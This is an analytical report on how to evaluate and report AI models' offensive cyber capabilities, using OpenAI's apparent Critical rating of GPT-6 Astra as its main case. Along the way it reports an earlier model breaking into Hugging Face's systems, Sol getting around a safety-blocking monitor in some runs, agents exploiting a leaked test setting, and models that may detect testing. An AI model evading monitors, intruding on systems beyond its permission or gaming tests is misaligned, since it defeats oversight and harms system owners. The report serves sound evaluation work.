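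False alarms do harm too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Many of the Astra workloads that OpenAI paused in August 2026 had to wait until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and describes "great cost and delays" to research. Some of this followed an earlier incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safeguards can also slow or stop legitimate work by defenders.

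On the other side, the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not publish a ratio for weighing the two sides, so outsiders cannot work out how much evidence OpenAI should require.

### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level in either of two ways. It can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them with no human help. Or it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The framework does not define how many systems count as "many" or which defenses make a system "hardened".

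On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is the logic of a rule-out test, but without a numerical limit or a stated chance of error.

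By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It cited benchmarks, including the perfect ExploitBench score that contamination may have inflated, and Astra's attacks on real software, which OpenAI's own experts supervised. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results but could not give Astra ideas or direct its research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents.

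In the browser test, Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit could run commands on the computer outside the browser's sandbox if someone opened a prepared web page. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and use them to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

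### What one success can prove

One verified success is enough to show that Astra can build an exploit for a hardened browser without human help, even if 20 further runs fail. More runs would show how often it succeeds.

The rigor has to come from checking that success rather than from repetition. Kaur gives the value of a reproduced success as evidence as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report one by mistake. If that chance is 1%, the result is 100 times as likely with a capable model as with an incapable one. The checks need to cover the target as well as the exploit. Astra's first browser exploit was real, but its target was not quite what the experts had thought.

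A single success in many attempts can prove that an attack is possible and also suggest that it is rare. Exactly one success in 520 attempts is about seven times as likely if the true success rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, because a 1% rate would typically produce about five successes.

The threshold refers to "many" systems, so testing whether Astra meets it requires a sample of systems. OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system. Even if these were the only two targets it tried, the 95% interval for the share of similar systems that Astra could compromise would be 34% to 100%. Irregular tested Astra on many more systems, and Astra's 86 successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI reports that none was against a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven Elite challenges, although its true success rate on such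 challenges could still be as high as 35%.

The evidence is therefore strong that Astra can break some hardened systems, but weaker that it can break many. Yet OpenAI justifies the rating under the first condition, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". The second condition does not require "many" systems, but it describes a complete attack, and a browser exploit is only part of one. AISI's Zero Energy results, published three months later, come closer to showing one. OpenAI was right to apply the Critical safeguards before settling these questions, because missing a real danger would do more harm than a false alarm. It was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A new version could specify how many systems a model has to compromise, and of what kind.

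### The case against more runs

Astra's rating also supports a serious objection to adopting fuzzing's statistical standards. More runs are worth doing only if some plausible result would change the decision, and here none would have. OpenAI had already applied its strictest safeguards when it could not rule out the danger, and the exploits then removed most of the remaining doubt. Repeating the 29-hour browser test 299 times in sequence would take almost a year, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. Running the tests in parallel would save time, but each run could use dozens of subagents and needed expert supervision.

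The differences between models are also often too large to be due to chance, and other errors are much larger than sampling error. In AISI's example, the same model solves 5% of tasks with one token budget and 30% with another. Testers may learn far more by improving the scaffold or making the network more realistic than by narrowing an interval around the wrong number. Under both OpenAI frameworks, any single round of testing counts as a lower bound on what a model can do. More failures under the same conditions cannot establish an upper bound, and failures on unrealistic tasks don't limit what the model could do in the real world.

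This objection is right about Astra's rating and any other evaluation that finds a clear, verified success. It is also right that testers should usually fix a bad test before repeating it. But the objection fails when the result is close to a limit, the model never succeeds, the test concerns safeguards, or the change between models is small.

### Where sampling error can change the decision

A model whose true score is exactly at a threshold will score below it in about half of all evaluations. Astra's rating for AI self-improvement may be such a close case. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research, and Astra scored 78%, below the level that would indicate High capability. That score corresponds to 32 bugs, with a 95% interval of 63% to 88%. Unless the threshold is above 88%, this test alone does not rule out that Astra's true ability on similar bugs reaches it. OpenAI also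 considered other tests, but making this one more precise would require more bugs rather than a better scaffold.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. One test measured whether models respect restrictions after a second model blocks an agent's action as unsafe. Sol exploited a weakness in the blocking system to get around it in 0.3% of runs, while Astra never tried to. To show with 95% confidence that Astra's rate is even below 0.3%, OpenAI would need 998 runs without an attempt. The company warns that a clean result in these tests doesn't guarantee that Astra will obey other restrictions elsewhere.

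Even a small failure rate in a safeguard matters because attackers can retry. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This is a large improvement over Sol, which refused 59%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation is not an estimate of the real risk, because the test prompts were deliberately difficult and the public version has further layers of protection.

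As safeguards improve, important differences between them become harder to measure. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past a safeguard at least once if it stops 99% of attacks, but only about a 10% chance if it stops 99.9%. Distinguishing the two safeguards with 80% power takes about 1,060 attempts on each.

Four outside organizations also searched for serious jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Each search probably involved many prompts but counts as one campaign under Kaur's definition. After four failed campaigns, the chance that a fifth equally skilled team would succeed could still be as high as 53%. The teams had more information than an ordinary attacker, which makes their failure more reassuring. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections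 against them.

Testers can miss a large increase in capability that builds up over several small updates. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which someone has to notice. If an update raises a model's success rate from 30% to 40%, testers need about 360 runs of each version to detect the change with 80% power, and with 30 runs of each they would usually miss it. Five such updates could take the model from 30% to 80% without any version testing as significantly better than the one before. Testers can catch this by also comparing every new version with the same old model, since 30 runs of each are plenty to tell 80% from 30%.

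## What a report on dangerous cyber capabilities should disclose

Several groups have written standards for reporting evaluations, but none designed theirs specifically for AI agents that attack computers. Schloegel and colleagues published a checklist, *Fuzzing Evaluation Guidelines* (fuzz-evaluator), with their review of 150 fuzzing papers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) for tests of AI agents of all kinds. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set 28 criteria for the reports companies publish with new models. They wrote the criteria for chemical and biological tests but think extending them to cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

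| | Fuzzing guidelines | ABC | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | At least 10 if possible, of 24 hours each | No number | State how many |
| Uncertainty | Significance test, effect size, intervals or similar | Statistical significance | Some measure of uncertainty |
| Settings | Hardware, time limit, seeds, versions | Tool versions, frozen test environment | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation |
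| Contamination | No item | Steps to prevent it, plans to update tasks | No item of its own |
| Scoring | Count confirmed bugs, not crashes | Check tasks for shortcuts and graders for errors | Describe the grading and its quality control |

None of the three asks for a list of excluded runs, although exclusions can change a result as much as the choice of test.

The fuzzing guidelines also rule out artificial bugs. That is understandable after LAVA-M, but it would also exclude DARPA's contest, where planted bugs made it possible to measure recall. Another rule, which applies directly to agents, is that researchers should not pick several programs that share much of their code, because these are close to one program counted several times.

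Of the three, ABC best covers whether a test measures what it should. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten. On the airline tasks of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some requests were impossible and the grader accepted an empty answer.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess is right, then infers the database's contents from the delay. The grader only checked whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This flaw inflated scores by about 32 percentage points.

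However, a good mark on a checklist doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's results are sound. Zhu and colleagues gave Cybench full marks for its tasks and grading, and zero for contamination and statistical significance. Yet Milner and colleagues found no good evidence behind 31% of the successes on Cybench.

STREAM's most useful requirement is that a report state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the company chose those scores before or after the test. But the criteria cover only reporting, so a company could satisfy all 28 with a badly designed test as long as it described the test fully.

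Government guidance is less settled. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. Comments closed in March, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version. Princeton University researchers urged the agency to treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough. The companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, demonstrates its methods with 22 models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, but not with agents working in a network.

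In November, NIST opened comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do things. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the international network of government testing bodies, does not cover tests of agents or how to interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and to METR.

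### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that if a company follows a voluntary code of practice, regulators presume that it complies with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand information, access models and order recalls.

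The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) often calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code's rules on settings as requiring testers to avoid underestimating the model and to match what likely attackers could do, for example by adapting the computing budget, scaffold and tools.

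The code also requires independent outside evaluators, whose access must include the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a company can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts, an exception that a company in a hurry might be tempted to use.

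California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. It does not specify a number of evaluation runs or any measure of uncertainty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

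The federal government has a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House announced in August that the framework was final but published neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were any good.

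### What one system card gives and omits

The system card for GPT-6 Astra is a good test of current practice because OpenAI used it to justify its first Critical cyber rating. The table compares the card's section on cyber capabilities with the standards.

| Item | What the card gives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Two written conditions for Critical | Benchmark scores that would count for or against the rating |
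| Runs | Five attempts per flaw on ExploitBench, four per task on SRE-Bench | Attempts on most other tests, including the expert-led ones |
| Excluded runs | Nothing | A count, or a statement that there were none |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Intervals for the scores |
| Results by task | Successes by category on one internal test | Results for individual tasks |
| Settings | Scaffold, reasoning effort and number of subagents in the expert-led tests | Token caps, and which safeguards were active |
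| Contamination | A warning about ExploitBench, and a newer set of flaws | How many of the 41 old tasks had the problem |
| Verification | A repaired grader for one public benchmark | How much the repair changed the scores |
| Baselines | The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Human results |

OpenAI could have filled many of these gaps, because it reports the same kinds of information elsewhere in the card. The table of jailbreak results includes 95% intervals. The biology section compares Astra with human experts and gives a threshold for each test. On a virology test, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

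The biology section also shows why readers need to know about safeguards. Astra scored 63% on one 60-question test, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. In the cyber section, OpenAI does not say how often Astra refused or whether it adjusted the scores for refusals.

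The card discloses more about faults in the tests. The public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser engines, did not reliably detect whether an agent had found the intended flaw. OpenAI reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer and added an agent that audits each solution. It also disclosed that one biology test had leaked a clue. Models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, and were not told that the answer was always exactly one. Some early versions of Astra inferred this from a setting whose name included "single_true".

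A public change log lists later corrections, including health scores that OpenAI revised because of a misconfigured test. When a company corrects a card without such a log, readers can't tell which version others have quoted.

### A standard for cyber evaluations

The standard below combines existing standards and adds items they lack. An item is essential if leaving it out could lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about whether a model is dangerous.

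| What to disclose | Status | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the decision rule, fixed before testing | Essential | Choosing a threshold that the model has already passed |
| Runs per task, and the reason for that number | Essential | Treating a test too small to find a danger as reassurance |
| Every excluded or repeated run, with the reason | Essential | Excusing failures, or mistaking server errors for refusals |
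| Intervals and effect sizes | Essential | Announcing a winner when chance could explain the gap |
| Results for each task, under code names if necessary | Essential | Treating repeated runs on a few tasks as independent evidence |
| Model version, scaffold, budget per run and active safeguards | Essential | Mistaking a low budget or a refusal for a lack of ability |
| Age of the tasks relative to the model's training data | Essential | Mistaking memory for skill |
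| How testers verified successes and merged duplicates | Essential | Counting shortcuts as attacks, or one flaw as many |
| An older model tested under the same conditions | Essential | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model |
| Known faults in the setup | Essential | Applying the result to conditions that the test did not have |
| Human results, and those of a trivial agent | Desirable | Misjudging how hard the tasks are |
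| Success rate at each budget | Desirable | Missing that the model was still improving at the limit |
| A public, dated copy of the plan | Desirable | Changing the plan without anyone noticing |
| Transcripts and code, open to the public or to an auditor | Desirable | Errors that nobody outside the company can find |

A company that reports one verified exploit does not need to disclose all of this, but it should still disclose the settings, how the exploit was checked, and any faults in the setup.

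Suppose a company has to decide whether a new model, N, needs stricter safeguards. It tests N and an older model, O, on 60 servers typical of small businesses. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often can N break into such a server without human help? |
| Decision rule | Apply stricter safeguards unless the whole 95% interval for N's average success rate is below 20% |
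| Runs | 5 per server, or 300 per model. If N's true rate were 10%, this plan would clear it about 90% of the time, assuming that scores vary between servers with a standard deviation of 24 points |
| Excluded runs | 7 of N's runs lost their connection, and the testers repeated them under a rule written beforehand. Counting all 7 as failures lowers N's score to 14.7% |
| Result | N succeeded in 46 of 300 runs, or 15.3% (95% interval 8% to 23%) |
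| Results by server | N never succeeded on 42 servers. It succeeded once on 6, twice on 4, three times on 3, four times on 2 and all five times on 3 |
| Settings | Final version of N, standard scaffold, 50 million tokens per run, refusals and monitoring turned off |
| Freshness | 45 servers had flaws disclosed after both models' training data ended, and N scored 14% on them. It scored 19% on the 15 with older flaws |
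| Verification | N submitted 52 flags. Two reviewers read those runs and rejected 6, where N had found the flag in a leftover file |
| Duplicates | The 18 servers that N broke into had 17 different flaws, because two used the same faulty library |
| Older model | O succeeded in 14 of 300 runs, or 4.7%. The gap is 10.7 points (95% interval 6 to 15) |
| Trivial agent | A script that tries default passwords broke into 2 servers |
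| Setup faults | 3 servers restarted every hour, which may have interrupted attacks. N never broke into any of them, and its score without them is 16.1% |
| Budget | N's success rate was still rising at 50 million tokens |

N's score is below 20%, but its interval extends above 20%, so the company has to apply the stricter safeguards. An analysis that wrongly treated the 300 runs as independent would have cleared the model, with a Wilson interval of 11.7% to 19.8%. Readers can detect this mistake by using the results by server to calculate the standard deviation of the scores, which is 29 points. Dividing that by the square root of 60 gives a standard error of 3.7 points, which produces the wider interval.

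The last entry in the table is another reason for caution, because N would probably have scored higher with a larger budget.

### What advance registration caught

In the example, the decision rule works only if the company can't change it after seeing the score. Medical researchers and social scientists prevent such changes by registering their plans before they collect data. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, did the same for a study of how much a second model, the verifier, helps a hacking agent. The agent looks for weaknesses in websites, and the verifier checks its findings before they go into a report.

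The study began with an unregistered pilot, in which five versions of the agent attacked a practice web shop three times each. Every run with all the controls scored higher than every run without the verifier, and the first write-up called this comparison "clean". Moutesidis then had a language model look for flaws in the pilot's methods. It found that the scoring program was a set of keyword rules tuned to the same 15 runs. The prompt for one version also told the agent that it was part of a controlled experiment.

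Chance alone could also explain the "clean" result. With three runs on each side, a result this one-sided occurs by chance 10% of the time. Five versions make ten possible comparisons, so chance would produce about one such result on average, and the pilot had exactly one.

For the next experiment, Moutesidis specified the outcomes, the tests, the order of the runs and the rule for exclusions in a dated document before the first run. The agent ran ten times with the verifier and ten times without it, and no runs had to be excluded. With the verifier, the agent rejected a median of two findings per run before reporting, compared with none without it (p = 0.00003). The median share of reported findings that were real was 47% with the verifier and 35% without.

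All six departures from the plan are listed. The most important is that Moutesidis changed the instructions after run 11, because the agent had twice accidentally overwritten a whole database table. Because the change is dated, readers can check the runs before and after it separately. The verifier's effect appears in both groups.

A third experiment, with 40 runs, shows most clearly what registration adds. A verifier may throw out real findings along with false ones, so Moutesidis required in advance that the full system keep at least 90% of the real findings, with 95% confidence. It kept 76 of 81, or 94%, which would have looked like a success in an ordinary report. But the lower confidence limit was 87.5%, so the system missed its target, and Moutesidis reported the miss. The 81 findings came from only ten runs and may not be independent, in which case the true lower limit is even lower.

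A plan registered in advance can still contain mistakes, but registration makes them easier to find and harder to hide. The review exposed the pilot's flaws. The registered answer key of 20 known weaknesses counted one of them twice, which raised the share found by about five percentage points in both versions. Language models also judged which findings were real, and the planned human check had not yet happened.

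### Cost, time and secrecy

Companies have real reasons for not doing all this. The most obvious is cost, though it may be less of an obstacle than it seems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, the 299 attempts needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $50,000, although failed attempts could cost more because they use the whole budget. This is little for a company that trains frontier models. Building the network and having experts check the results are harder to scale.

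Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but the stopping rule has to account for checking the results repeatedly. If testers check an ordinary p-value after each of five equal batches and stop at the first result below 0.05, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

The classic method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible success rates after every run, such as an acceptable rate of 2% and a dangerous rate of 10%.

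1. A failure has a probability of 98% at the acceptable rate and 90% at the dangerous one. Each failure therefore multiplies the evidence for "acceptable" by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.
2. A success is five times as likely at the dangerous rate, so each success divides the evidence by 5.
3. The testers stop when the evidence reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, which keeps the chance of each kind of error at about 5%.

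Under the sequential test, 35 failures in a row would clear the model, while successes in the first two runs would be enough to call it dangerous. The test takes about 55 runs on average if the true success rate is 2%, and about 40 if it is 10%, compared with 89 for a fixed plan with the same error rates. But a success rate calculated from a test that stopped early tends to be too extreme, so evaluators should report the stopping rule and use a confidence interval designed for it.

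Short deadlines are a more serious problem. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical. But much of the work does not depend on the new model, so a company can write the decision rule, build the targets and test the older model months earlier, leaving only the new model's runs. If these are not finished by the release date, the company can disclose that in the report and keep the stricter safeguards until they are. STREAM also calls for companies to disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release, which would show readers when a company was rushed.

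Publishing some details could help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, to protect systems that may still be unpatched. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give such details to an independent body, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. This is realistic, since several developers already share many details with national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). SB 53 allows companies to redact sensitive material, but they must explain what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

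Secrecy does not justify leaving out statistics. The number of runs, the exclusions and the results for "server 17" tell an attacker almost nothing.

Finally, companies withdraw or change their models, so outsiders may not be able to repeat a test. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it released. Archived transcripts would partly solve this problem, because researchers could check them for shortcuts or apply a better grader years later. Erdem's logs, for example, showed that Claude's "refusals" were server errors. But transcripts can't show what the model would have done with a larger budget or a different prompt. To test that, the company would have to keep the exact model and let auditors run it.

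### Who could enforce a standard

Fuzzing researchers have had clear guidelines since 2018, but most papers published after that still had no statistical test. AI companies have even less reason to follow voluntary advice, because a strict report can delay a product or make a rival's model look safer.

Conferences can improve reporting in academic papers by requiring authors to complete a checklist. McCaslin and colleagues cite the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. But reviewers have to check the right things. The FishFuzz paper earned two badges from its conference, for available code and working code, even though it measured coverage in a way that favored its own fuzzer. System cards do not go through conference review.

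Auditors are better placed to check a company's claims if they can see the raw records. They can't tell from the system card alone how many runs the company left out. With a log of every run, they could count the exclusions, recalculate the intervals and read a random sample of the successes. They could also hold the dated plan, so that the company couldn't write several plans and publish the one that fits the results.

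Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and may avoid strict ones. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated official emissions tests by making its diesel cars behave differently during them. AI evaluators face a similar risk from models that can detect when they are being tested. Some of an auditor's tests should therefore use tasks and settings that the company has not seen.

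Law can make audits compulsory and give auditors a right to the records, but it is less suited to setting statistical requirements. If a law required 30 runs, companies would do 30 whether the question needed 12 or 1,000, and they could still run them all on a single target. It would be better to require a decision rule, a reason for the number of runs, a full account of exclusions, and results for each task. Auditors would then judge whether the reason for the number of runs is good. EU regulators could already ask for these disclosures under their new powers. In the United States, the Illinois audits are the most obvious place to start, but the first are not due until 2028.
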